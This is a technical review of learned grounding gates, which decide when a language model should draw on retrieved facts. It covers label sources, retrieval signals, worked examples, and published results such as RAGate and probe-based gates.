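# Learned gates for factual grounding: switching external knowledge on for factual text and off for creative text

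## What a grounding gate does and why one might be wanted

Grounding means making a language model's output depend on an outside source of facts, such as a database, a set of retrieved documents or a web search. A grounding gate is a learned component that controls how strong this dependence is, switching it on for some text and off for the rest. Most published gates are used in question answering, where they reduce the number of searches and keep irrelevant material out of the answer. A more ambitious aim is for a gate to distinguish factual writing from creative writing, so that a question about a phone battery gets a checked figure and a poem is unaffected. Gupta (2025) states this aim explicitly in *Fact Grounded Attention*.

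### How a model writes, and where its facts come from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the step. The model doesn't look anything up during this process, so any fact it writes has to come from the text so far or from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call the knowledge held in the weights *parametric knowledge*.

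This store has gaps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as a frozen snapshot of world knowledge that contains nothing about events after its training data ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a general-purpose model has little on private material, such as a company's internal documents, and that it produces plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, when it goes beyond what it reliably stored.

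A language model's false statements can be as fluent as its true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The researchers explain that spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from other information, so a model whose training data included the date once or never can only produce a plausible guess. They derive a lower bound on errors for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

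Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the human raters whose preferences steer this later training also often favour a confident answer over a hedged one, which further encourages guessing. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether a model had the fact. A short review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. These signals may be a better guide, and several kinds of gate try to read them.

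The usual way to give a model outside facts is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system splits a document collection into passages, searches them for matches to the request, and adds the best few to the prompt. Web search works similarly, but uses a search engine instead of a private collection. In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, the model received up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and a URL. A fact database holds separate entries instead of passages, and some systems feed those entries directly into the network. During training, *Co-LMLM* (2026) moves factual phrases out of the weights and into an external index, and the model learns when to look them up.

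### The gate

One formula covers the general idea:

output = base model + *g* × external contribution, with *g* between 0 and 1

The base model is what the weights alone would produce, the external contribution is the change the outside source would make, and *g* is the gate's output.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The festival takes place in" and only two candidates matter, Milan with a score of 2 and Turin with a score of 1. These numbers are invented, but the probabilities below follow from the standard conversion of scores into probabilities. Without outside information, the model gives Turin a probability of 27%. A database entry for the festival names Turin and would add 3 to Turin's score. With *g* = 1, Turin's probability rises to 88%. With *g* = 0.5 it is 62%, and with *g* = 0 the entry has no effect. Pasting passages into a prompt does not literally add to the scores,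 but the formula still describes it if the external contribution is defined as the difference between what the model writes with the passages and what it writes without them.

A *soft gate* can take any value from 0 to 1 and scales the source's influence accordingly. A *hard gate* can only be 0 or 1. Retrieval systems mostly use hard gates because a system either runs a search or does not.

Gates also differ in how often they are set. A *prompt-level gate* is set once per request, before the model writes anything. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built one from small classifiers that read the model's internal state after the last word of the request. A *token-level gate* is set again at every token, so it could in principle open for a date in the middle of a story and close after it. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026)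 contains a soft token-level gate, which balances the trained weights against a memory that the network updates as it reads. The researchers fed in the Wikipedia article on Sakana AI, a company absent from the training data, and plotted the gate's value word by word. In one of the lower layers it stayed high for almost every token, which shows that a token-level gate does not necessarily track facts.

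### Reasons to have one, and the reason to do without

The simplest reason to want a gate is to save time and computation. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) lists what retrieval adds: the delay of the search, a longer text for the model to process, and storage for the index. A gate avoids the first two when it skips retrieval, but running the gate also takes time. According to *Know Before You Fetch* (2026), if the skipped requests would have taken an average amount of time, the gate saves time only when the share of requests it skips exceeds its own delay divided by the delay of retrieving and reading. For example, if the gate takes 50 milliseconds and retrieving and reading take 500, it must skip more than one request in ten. A gate may not skip that many. With a limit of two passages per question, the policy in that study skipped retrieval for 19% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia collection,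 and for none in two collections of real search-engine queries.

Retrieved passages can also match the words of a request but have nothing to do with its substance, and some of this irrelevant material leaks into the output. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding retrieved text to every mathematics problem often lowered scores, while letting the model choose when to search raised them by 6.4 percentage points on one test and 1.1 on another.

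The concern about creative writing is harder to establish. Cheng and colleagues repeat the common claim that retrieval can impair a model's creativity when a request needs no outside facts. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (Glazer, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. In two mid-sized models, the study identified the ten internal parts that contributed most to creativity scores on short stories. Neutralising these parts one at a time raised accuracy on factual questions in several cases, by far more than neutralising randomly chosen parts did. So invention and factual error depend partly on the same internal mechanisms, though the experiment did not test the effect of adding outside knowledge.

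Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested retrieval only on programming puzzles and saw little change in how original the results were. They left it out of their story-writing test because there was no obvious collection of documents to retrieve from. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), research ideas generated from the same set of papers resembled one another more than ideas generated without papers, but using different sets of papers could widen the range of ideas. None of these studies measured how retrieved passages affect poems or stories, so the worry that retrieval harms creative writing is reasonable but unresolved.

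The argument against a gate is that a good enough model could receive retrieved text for every request and ignore what it does not need. *RARE* (2025) sets out the standard this would require, which is that a model that answers a question correctly on its own should still do so whatever the search returns. If models met that standard, a gate would save time and money but could not improve any answers. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested how close 11 models of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 generation come to it. All of them scored above 75% on each of three measures, one of which is how often the answer with retrieval was at least as good as the answer without. These scores are respectable, but they leave room for many answers that retrieval made worse. The models were notably less robust when giving long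 answers than short ones.

Wu and colleagues probably supply the best arguments both for and against a gate. They had seven models describe people, places and things taken from real chat logs while never searching, always searching, or searching when the model saw fit. Always searching did at least as well as the model's own choice for all seven. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with constant search and 0.85 when it chose for itself. These results favor leaving search on. But picking the better of the two answers for each item, with hindsight, would have raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.94, and across the seven models this ideal was 0.05 to 0.13 above constant search. Gate builders aim to close that gap, though part of it is out of reach because a real gate has no hindsight.

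Whether a model ignores useless passages also depends on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model on 147 questions, each with three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. The model declined every question. Without passages, which required a different instruction, it got 83.7% right. Many systems use similarly strict instructions to prevent hallucination, and a model following them cannot ignore useless passages and answer from its own knowledge.

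### Two ways to be wrong

Cheng and colleagues list everyday requests that a gate should treat differently, such as "Who is the CEO of Google?" and "Write a few lines of an original poem." A hard gate can be on or off for each of these two, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Gate opens | Gate stays shut |
|---|---|---|
| **"Who is the CEO of Google?"** (needs a current fact) | Correct: the answer rests on an up-to-date source | **Missed opening**: the answer rests on old training data and may name a former CEO |
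| **"Write a few lines of an original poem."** (needs no outside fact) | **False opening**: the system searches for nothing useful, and scraps of web text may reach the poem | Correct: the model writes unaided |

A false opening applies grounding to text that doesn't need it or is made worse by it. Some false openings only waste a little time. A missed opening leaves the text without facts it needs. This is hard to notice because the ungrounded answer looks just like a grounded one. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, calls this a "silent failure mode" and attributes it to systems that overestimate their internal knowledge.

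### Three questions in one phrase

The table takes for granted that everyone agrees on which text "needs" grounding. The phrase in fact runs together three questions:

- Is the text meant to be true?
- Does the model lack the fact?
- Would the available source help?

A question can call for a true answer even when a search would not help. Almost any model has stored the answer to "Who is the author of Harry Potter?", so a search adds only delay. DeepSeek-V3 did not have the answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a search would still be useless if no page in the index gave the date. A story can continue in many equally good ways, so the model's confidence in any one next word is low, and a gate that treats low confidence as a sign of a missing fact may open where there is no fact to find. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026), a paper on mental-health questions, defines the need for retrieval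 differently, by criteria such as coping support and safety rather than by gaps in factual knowledge.

Separating factual from creative text requires judging only whether the text is meant to be true, which may well be the easiest of the three judgements. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of several criteria and tested them on tasks where guessing would score 50%. The classifier for requests needing factual knowledge was right 99.66% of the time, and the one for whether the model already had the answer was right 72.56% of the time. The higher figure probably overstates how well the method works, since the training examples of factual requests came from question-answering collections and the others from a general set of instructions, and a classifier could tell many of them apart by form alone. Even so, the gap is wide, and a gate that recognises factual questions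 almost perfectly may be mediocre at judging whether the model needs help with them.

Predicting whether the source would help is harder still. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the open model GPT-OSS-120B needed help with 350 of 500 items, and searching improved its answer on 154 of them, or 44%. On the other 150, where it did well alone, searching made 48 answers worse. They then trained small predictors on the models' internal states. For most models, these predicted the need for help more accurately than the model's own statements did, but predictors of whether a search would help were unreliable. Their explanation is that need depends only on the model and the task, while the benefit of a search also depends on what it returns, which is unknown when the gate has to decide.

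## Deciding which prompts should open the gate

To train a gate, builders need example prompts labelled open or shut. The gate learns to reproduce those labels, so if builders mark trivia questions, it will detect trivia questions, even if they hoped it would detect missing knowledge. Builders have taken labels from five places: the genre or intent of the request, a person's judgement of each turn, the contents of a fact database, a comparison of the model's output with and without the external source, and a test of whether the model already answers correctly unaided. The first two depend only on the request. The other three also depend on the source, the model or both, so they are more informative but can go out of date when the source or model changes.

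### Labels from the request alone

Genre is the natural starting point for a gate meant to separate factual text from creative text. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 24,000 conversations between members of the public and models that could search the web. Three of the researchers read 100 English prompts, described in their own words what each user wanted, and merged their notes into nine categories.

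| Intent | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Factual Lookup | "Who invented lambda calculus?" |
| Information Synthesis | "Summarize the main events of the French Revolution." |
| Analysis | "Analyze the pros and cons of nuclear energy." |
| Recommendation | "Best laptop for machine learning under $1500." |
| Explanation | "Can you explain the Heisenberg uncertainty principle?" |
| Guidance | "How do I renew my passport online?" |
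| Text Processing | "Translate this paragraph from Spanish to English." |
| Creative Generation | "Write a short fantasy story set on Mars." |
| Other | "The table hit my head." |

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then labelled the whole collection for about $20. It gave every prompt a primary intent, and a secondary one where the user clearly had another goal, so a request for a biography in verse can count as both creative and factual.

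Only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups, but more than that depended on facts. In a separate check on 100 prompts from the same service, a model classified 61% as requests for current information about real people, events or products. Answering the laptop question, for instance, requires today's prices, although its category is Recommendation. A gate that opened only for Factual Lookup would miss many such prompts, so the builder still has to decide which of the nine categories should open it. About 5% of sampled prompts were requests for creative writing, against 20% on a general chat service run by the same platform. Training a gate on the search prompts would therefore provide few examples of creative requests, for which it should stay closed.

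To check the labels, Miroyan and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with people on 150 prompts in English, Russian and Chinese and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.812. Kappa measures agreement after subtracting what luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 prompts and each marks 80 of them "shut". If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 68. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

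The 0.812 figure counts a match on either of a prompt's top two intents as agreement. By the same lenient measure, the human labellers reached 0.79 with one another, so the model's labels matched people's about as well as people's labels matched each other's. On the primary intent alone, agreement among the human labellers was 0.65. Some of those disagreements would disappear if a builder reduced the nine categories to two, since confusing Factual Lookup with Information Synthesis does no harm if both open the gate.

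Agreement also depends on how cleanly the categories divide real conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, tested two classifiers against human labels on 194 conversations. One sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use, and reached 88% accuracy and a kappa of 0.82. The other sorted them into asking, doing and expressing, and reached 81% accuracy but a kappa of only 0.55. People agreed with only 35% of its "expressing" labels. Most expressive conversations combined a personal disclosure with a concrete request, and a single label cannot describe both.

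Different taxonomies can also put the same request on opposite sides of the gate. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in an earlier study also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Their scheme puts recipes under seeking information, as does an adapted version in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026). But a recipe fits best under Guidance in the Search Arena taxonomy, along with instructions for replacing a laptop battery.

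Annotators can read the conversation at each turn and decide whether the next reply needs outside facts, without using fixed categories. RAGate, a gate for dialogue systems, was trained on human labels of this kind. Annotators can use context that a genre label ignores, but they have to guess what the model knows.

Language models that stand in for annotators have the same problem. In *VoxMind* (2026), a model scores each request from 0 to 4 for how much it needs an external tool. Live information and private data score high, while creative writing and general world knowledge score low. This scale treats general knowledge as something every model has. The decisions also depend heavily on which model makes them. In *Decide Then Retrieve*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two Qwen2.5 models decide when to retrieve for the same five question sets. The model with 7 billion weights chose retrieval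 for 0.1% of questions on average, and the one with 72 billion chose it for 51.4%.

### Labels from the source and the model

A builder with a fact database can label a prompt "open" whenever the database contains the answer. This produces *silver labels*, which come from an automatic rule instead of a person. Gupta used silver labels to train Fact Grounded Attention. Labels can also be generated automatically for document collections. In *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026), the retrieval system labels users' queries as answerable or not.

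Such labels measure the source's coverage, not whether the model needed the fact or the user wanted one. They also depend heavily on the matching rule. Checking that the prompt and an entry share a name is easier than checking that the entry answers the question, but the easier check would label a request for a poem about peonies "open" because peonies have an entry.

The builder can measure the source's benefit directly by running the model on a prompt with and without the source, then labeling the prompt "open" if the source improved the answer. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on prompts from real users in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They gave four models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. When a model had searched, they reran the prompt on that model with search disabled, and an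 automatic judge scored both answers out of 5.

With search, GPT-5.3-chat's average factuality rose from 2.81 to 3.50, and its completeness and relevance also rose. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completeness rose from 3.30 to 3.47, but its factuality fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Based on these averages, a builder would open the gate for Claude on these prompts if they cared more about completeness than factuality.

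Labels for single prompts are less reliable than these averages. The judge came within one point of human scores only 67–77% of the time, and a one-point error is large when the gain from searching is often less than a point. The model's own output also varies, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines excess searching over a whole set of questions because individual runs are too noisy. A question-by-question estimate in the same paper found that the models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. A builder who wants reliable labels should therefore repeat both runs several times, which multiplies the compute needed.

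Testing the model unaided uses fewer resources because it needs no retrieval. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran each of four small open models ten times per question without tools. They labelled a question as needing a tool if the model failed even once. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, they labelled 14.5% as needing a tool for Qwen3-8B and 52.1% for Llama-3.2-3B. The shares were closer on 817 factual questions, from 26% to 31%, but the models still differed in which questions they could answer, so one fixed set of labels would be wrong for at least some of them.

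The ten-run rule is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, and one failure is enough to label the question "needs help". That may suit a medical assistant, where occasional errors matter, but the rule will open the gate for many questions the model nearly always gets right.

A model may also know only part of an answer. *GistPilot* (2026), a system that recalls a user's past conversations, replaces the yes-or-no label with four grades: a complete answer, some correct specifics, a vague sense of the topic, and nothing usable. Several stronger models compare the unaided answer with the evidence and vote on the grade, and examples they disagree on get less weight in training. Invented specifics count as nothing usable, so that a fluent guess isn't mistaken for partial knowledge.

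A correct unaided answer may also be luck. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) divides questions into those inside and outside the models' knowledge. Without searching, models correctly answered 98.5–99.5% of the inside questions, but also 19–39% of the outside questions, partly because prior knowledge or elimination was enough for some of them. GPT-5 mini and Grok left about 12% of the outside questions unanswered even after a search.

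### Six prompts under five schemes

Consider a small model whose only source is a year-old encyclopaedic database. The database covers people, places and plants but has no recipes. The labels below come from applying each rule by hand, under these assumptions:

- The intent scheme opens for Factual Lookup and Information Synthesis, and considers only the latest message.
- Human annotators read the whole conversation and mark the prompts whose answers they would want to look up.
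- The model always gets the tunnel's opening year right, but in two runs out of ten it names Sydney as the capital of Australia.
- Captain Varga is a character the user invented earlier in the chat, where the user also gave her age.

| Prompt | Intent | Human judgement | Answer in database | With and without | Unaided answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When did the Gotthard rail tunnel open?" | Open | Open | Open | Shut | Shut |
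| "Write a poem about peonies." | Shut | Shut | Shut | No label | No label |
| "Give me a recipe for lentil soup." | Shut | Shut | Shut | Shut | No label |
| "How old is Captain Varga?" | Open | Shut | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| "Who won yesterday's election?" | Open | Open | Shut | Shut | Open |
| "Name the capital of Australia." | Open | Shut | Open | Open | Open |

The intent scheme opens the gate for four prompts, and the with-and-without comparison opens it for only one. Human judgement, the database and the unaided test each open it for a different pair of prompts.

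The tunnel and Australian capital questions show why people are poor judges of which facts a model can recall. An annotator would want to look up the tunnel but not the capital, whereas the model needs retrieval only for the capital. Neither the model nor the database contains the answer to the election question. *Look It Up* (2025) treats questions whose answers change as always requiring retrieval, which is sensible with live web search but useless with last year's encyclopaedia.

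A question about the fictional Captain Varga's age looks factual if the labeller sees only the latest message. The correct answer is in the conversation, but an open gate might retrieve the age of a real Captain Varga. A labelling prompt in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) would catch this, provided the labeller saw the earlier messages. It distinguishes true statements, statements with false details about real things, and statements about invented things. Few retrieval labels treat the third category separately.

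The request for Australia's capital is phrased as a command, and wording can cause errors in both labels and model behavior. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, changing only the verb from "write" to "discuss" could switch a model from calling a tool to replying directly. The classifier in *Unified Active Retrieval* (Cheng et al., 2024) was trained on questions and general instructions, so it might well misclassify a factual command.

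### Why labels go stale

If the builder changed the model or the database, intent labels and human judgements would stay the same, but the other labels might change. With live web search as the source, the election prompt would become "open" in the database and with-and-without columns. With a stronger model that always named Canberra, the Australian prompt would become "shut" in the with-and-without and unaided columns.

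Chen and colleagues express the dependence as a rule. Retrieval is worthwhile only when

P(retrieval finds the right passage) × P(model answers correctly from it) > P(model answers correctly unaided)

For a given question, the retrieval system determines the first probability and the model mainly determines the other two. With invented values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the left side is 0.72, which exceeds 0.6, so the label is "open". If a new model raises the second probability to 0.95 and the third to 0.8, the left side becomes 0.76 and the label changes to "shut". The label also changes to "shut" if the old model stays but the collection falls out of date and the first probability drops to 0.6, because the left side is then 0.54. The rule assumes that a model never answers correctly from wrong passages, so it somewhat understates the value of retrieval for models that can ignore them.

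In their results, changing the model reversed the average effect of retrieval. On 2,032 questions from the WebQuestions collection, adding three retrieved passages raised the share of exactly correct answers from 22.6% to 24.7% for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, but lowered it from 25.4% to 22.9% for the one with 72 billion. A gate trained on labels made with the smaller model would have opened on some questions where the larger one did better alone. A builder who upgrades the model should therefore label the prompts again, which adds to the cost of each upgrade.

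### No common score for facts and poems

In the same experiment, the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose with retrieval for the larger model too, from 39.6 to 41.0. So even for short factual answers, whether the source appears to help can depend on the measure.

Creative text is harder to label because it has no reference answer, so the unaided test cannot label the peony poem at all. The with-and-without comparison could produce two poems, one with a line about flowering seasons taken from the database, but we would still need a way to decide which was better. A factuality score would not settle this. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that the same kind of invention that counts as an error in an answer can be valuable in creative writing. For this reason, Glazer and colleagues used separate tests, measuring factuality by accuracy on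 questions and creativity on story-writing tasks, one of which asks for a story of at most five sentences containing three given words. But there is no set way to weigh creativity scores against accuracy scores. Asking people which version they prefer, as Miroyan and colleagues did for whole answers, puts both kinds of text on one scale, but a preference may reflect length or layout as much as quality.

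Builders tend to label creative requests "shut" by rule. For the 2024 classifiers, GPT-4 identified the instructions that needed no facts, and *VoxMind* places creative writing at the low end of its scale. A gate trained this way can learn to recognise a request for a poem, but its labels don't show whether grounding would make the poem worse.

Cheng and colleagues combined four kinds of label in a fixed order. Their system retrieves if the user explicitly asks for it. Otherwise, it skips retrieval for requests that need no factual knowledge. For the rest, it retrieves if the answer changes over time or the model does not already know it. The researchers counted a trivia question as known only if all ten of the model's sampled answers were correct. Explicit requests for retrieval were scarce in existing data, so they wrote ten by hand, had a model expand them to 3,000, and attached them to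 half of the training prompts.

If every classifier worked perfectly, this procedure would keep the gate shut for the tunnel and poem prompts and open it for the election and Australian capital prompts. For the recipe and Captain Varga prompts, the result would depend on whether the labeller thought they needed factual knowledge. No step checks whether the source has the answer, so with the year-old encyclopaedia the system would still look up yesterday's election and find nothing.

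## Gates that decide whether to retrieve

A retrieval gate has to decide whether to search before the results are known. It can decide once, when the request arrives, or several times, at pauses in the writing. Published gates use five signals available at those moments: the wording of the request, the names in it, the model's uncertainty over its next tokens, the model's internal state, and a statement from the model that a search is needed.

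### Wording and names

The gates that need the least computation decide without running the language model that answers the question. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) trains small classifiers on information about the question alone. One classifier uses the probability that the question takes each of nine forms, such as a count, a comparison, a superlative or a yes/no question. Another uses an estimate of how much reasoning the question requires. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) had already used difficulty in a similar way. Its classifier, a small language model, sorts questions into three levels, and the system answers the easiest without searching, searches once for the middle level and searches repeatedly for the hardest.

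A gate can also use the names in a question to decide whether to search. Models tend to store more about things that many people have written about, so an obscure name suggests that the model may lack the facts. *AQA* (2024) traces this idea to a 2023 gate by Mallen and colleagues, which searches only if the question names something little known. Software matches each name in the question to a database entry, then looks up how popular that entry is. Marina and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views.

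The tests of these gates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 500 questions from each of six collections. The table covers three of the six: real search-engine queries (Natural Questions), trivia (TriviaQA) and questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the share of questions for which the system searched. The ideal gate is hypothetical and always makes the right choice.

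| Gate | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 (0%) | 63.6 (0%) | 28.6 (0%) |
| Always search | 49.6 (100%) | 61.0 (100%) | 41.0 (100%) |
| Form of the question | 49.6 (88%) | 64.0 (29%) | 39.6 (88%) |
| Popularity of names | 49.8 (92%) | 63.2 (15%) | 41.0 (94%) |
| Uncertainty over next tokens | 50.6 (58%) | 65.0 (22%) | 41.4 (99%) |
| Ideal gate | 60.8 (55%) | 73.6 (36%) | 46.0 (71%) |

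The popularity gate ran a search for nearly every question in collections where searching helped on average, and for few questions in collections where it hurt, so its scores were close to those of the better fixed setting (always or never searching) for each collection. That is useful if a builder doesn't know which setting suits the traffic, but it falls well short of identifying the individual questions that need a search. The ideal gate scored about 10 points higher than every real gate on Natural Questions. With only 500 questions per collection, the one-point differences between real gates could easily be chance.

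Both signals have weaknesses outside question answering. A request for a poem doesn't fit naturally into any of the nine forms of question. Popularity may indicate what a model has stored, but not whether the text is meant to be true. Captain Varga, the invented character from the earlier example, has no page views, so a popularity gate might search when the user asks for another chapter about her. The gate could also skip retrieval for "Who is the CEO of Google?" because Google is famous, even though the answer may have changed since the model was trained.

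### Uncertainty over the next tokens

The uncertainty gate in the table uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The gate uses the highest entropy in a draft answer because one uncertain token, such as a year, can make the whole answer wrong. FLARE, a 2023 method, applies a similar test as the model writes and searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold. Other methods sample several answers and measure how much they agree.

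These gates have to run the model to get their signal, and some run it many times. On Natural Questions, the entropy gate averaged 1.7 model calls per question. Rowen, which checks whether answers stay the same across languages and models, averaged 29.5 calls and scored slightly lower than the entropy gate, at 49.4%. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 general measures of uncertainty with eight methods designed for adaptive retrieval, and found that the general measures gave answers of similar quality with less computation.

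The same study tested the gates on kinds of data they had not been trained on. Answer quality barely changed, but the gates became much worse at distinguishing questions the model could answer on its own from those it couldn't. A developer who monitored only answer quality could easily miss this decline.

A more basic problem is that a model can be uncertain without missing a fact, for example when the writing is open-ended or when the model is choosing between two spellings of a name. A model can also be confident and wrong, and then the gate fails to retrieve when it should.

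### Internal states and the model's own decision

A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers inside the model instead of its output. Cheng and colleagues, whose four probes appeared in earlier sections, compared their system with three other gates on the same benchmark. FLARE uses token probabilities. SKR uses a separate small language model, trained to predict from the question whether the main model can answer it without retrieval. Self-RAG trains the main model to produce a special token that calls for retrieval, and searches if that token's probability is high enough.

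The table gives accuracy on two of the benchmark's four tests for gates built on models with 7 billion weights. Guessing would score 50%.

| Gate | Does the request need facts? | Does the model lack the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 56.76% | 53.59% |
| SKR | 42.94% | 70.28% |
| Self-RAG | 72.82% | 55.95% |
| Four probes combined | 90.38% | 72.32% |

The first test comes closest to separating factual from creative text. Half of its 8,000 prompts are general instructions that need no outside facts. Cheng and colleagues' examples are a rap about staying positive and a few lines of an original poem. FLARE did little better than guessing, even though Cheng and colleagues had searched for its best threshold on this benchmark. They blame poor calibration in the chat models, though the freedom of open-ended writing may also have contributed. SKR scored below chance, which is less surprising because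 it learned only from trivia questions.

The four probes did much better, partly because their training data came from the same sources as the test. Their 90.38% is still well below the 99.66% that the probe for factual requests scored alone. Most of the drop probably comes from trivia rather than poems. A quarter of the test consists of trivia questions that the model cannot answer, and for those the system relies on the probe for missing knowledge, which is right about 73% of the time. If that probe's errors are spread evenly, they alone would lower the score by about 7 points. The combined system may therefore have recognised creative requests more than 90% of the time, but Cheng and colleagues give no separate score for them.

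Other tests show that a question's form can mislead a probe. The system based on the 7-billion-weight model retrieved for 49.7% of the questions in DROP, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer. Its accuracy was 52.55%, compared with 57.67% without retrieval. The training data used ordinary factual questions as examples of requests that need facts, so the probe may have classified questions about a supplied passage the same way. The 13-billion-weight version retrieved for only 3.7% of the same questions. Both versions almost never retrieved for school arithmetic problems.

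More training of the same kind did not remove the main weakness. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the whole smaller model to judge whether it had the answer, accuracy rose only from 72.56% to 75.65%. Probes also require access to the model's internal numbers, which providers of closed models rarely allow, and builders must retrain them for each new model.

Prompting the model to request searches itself avoids both requirements. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, the instructions let Llama 3.1 8B write a search query between two tags whenever it needed a formula or definition. The system then paused the model, ran the search and inserted the results. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the model searched more often when problems were harder, from 14.0% of the easiest to 60.4% of the hardest.

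The searches themselves added little. On MATH-500, retrieval helped on 25 problems and hurt on 25. The model was right 63.7% of the time when it chose not to search and, judging from the overall score, about 30% of the time when it did. The paper treats the higher figure as evidence that the model can judge its own competence, and compares it with the 44.2% that the same model scored without a search tool. But the 44.2% covers all the problems, including the harder ones the model tended to search on, so some of the difference would appear even if the model had just searched whenever a problem looked hard.

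A stated decision also varies greatly from model to model, as the two Qwen2.5 models in the previous section showed.

### RAGate

In *Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Conversational Systems*, Wang, Sen and colleagues (2024) present RAGate, a gate that decides at each turn of a conversation whether the next reply should use outside knowledge. They were concerned that retrieving at every turn makes replies narrow. In their opening example, a user asks for things to do, and the reply without retrieved text offers more variety than the reply with it, which assumes particular tastes.

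The gate is a function *f* with two possible values:

*f*(*c*) = 1: reply = *g*(*c*, *e*)

*f*(*c*) = 0: reply = *g*(*c*)

Here *c* is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message, *e* is the retrieved text, and *g* is the model that generates the reply. This is a hard, prompt-level gate. A variant, *f*(*c*, *e*), also takes the retrieved text as input, so the search must run first, but the gate could in principle reject useless results.

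Wang and colleagues built three versions:

- The prompted version asks Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion weights, whether outside knowledge would help, and accepts only "True" or "False". Some prompts include two worked examples.
- The fine-tuned version trains the smaller Llama 2 on labelled conversations. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added ones.
- The attention classifier is a small network trained from scratch. It uses attention, the mechanism by which language models relate each word to the others, but its output is a yes-or-no decision instead of text.

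The labels come from KETOD, a collection of 5,324 dialogues in which a system helps users with tasks such as finding restaurants or checking the weather. Human annotators marked about 12.1% of its 52,063 turns as needing added knowledge. A set of 33,761 short texts supplies that knowledge.

Because so few turns need knowledge, a gate that never opened would be right almost 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the gate's openings that fall on turns humans labelled as needing knowledge, and recall is the share of those labelled turns for which the gate opens. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

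| Version and input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, best result | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, conversation only | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Attention classifier, conversation only | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned, with draft reply and names | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned, with draft reply, names and retrieved text | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The prompted gates were barely better than chance at picking out the turns that need knowledge. If 12.1% of turns need it, opening the gate at random gives a precision of about 0.12, and opening it every time gives an F1 of about 0.22. The best prompted gate had a lower F1 than retrieving on every turn. These are old, small models, and a current one might do better, but Wang and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that a general model can guess when people want added facts.

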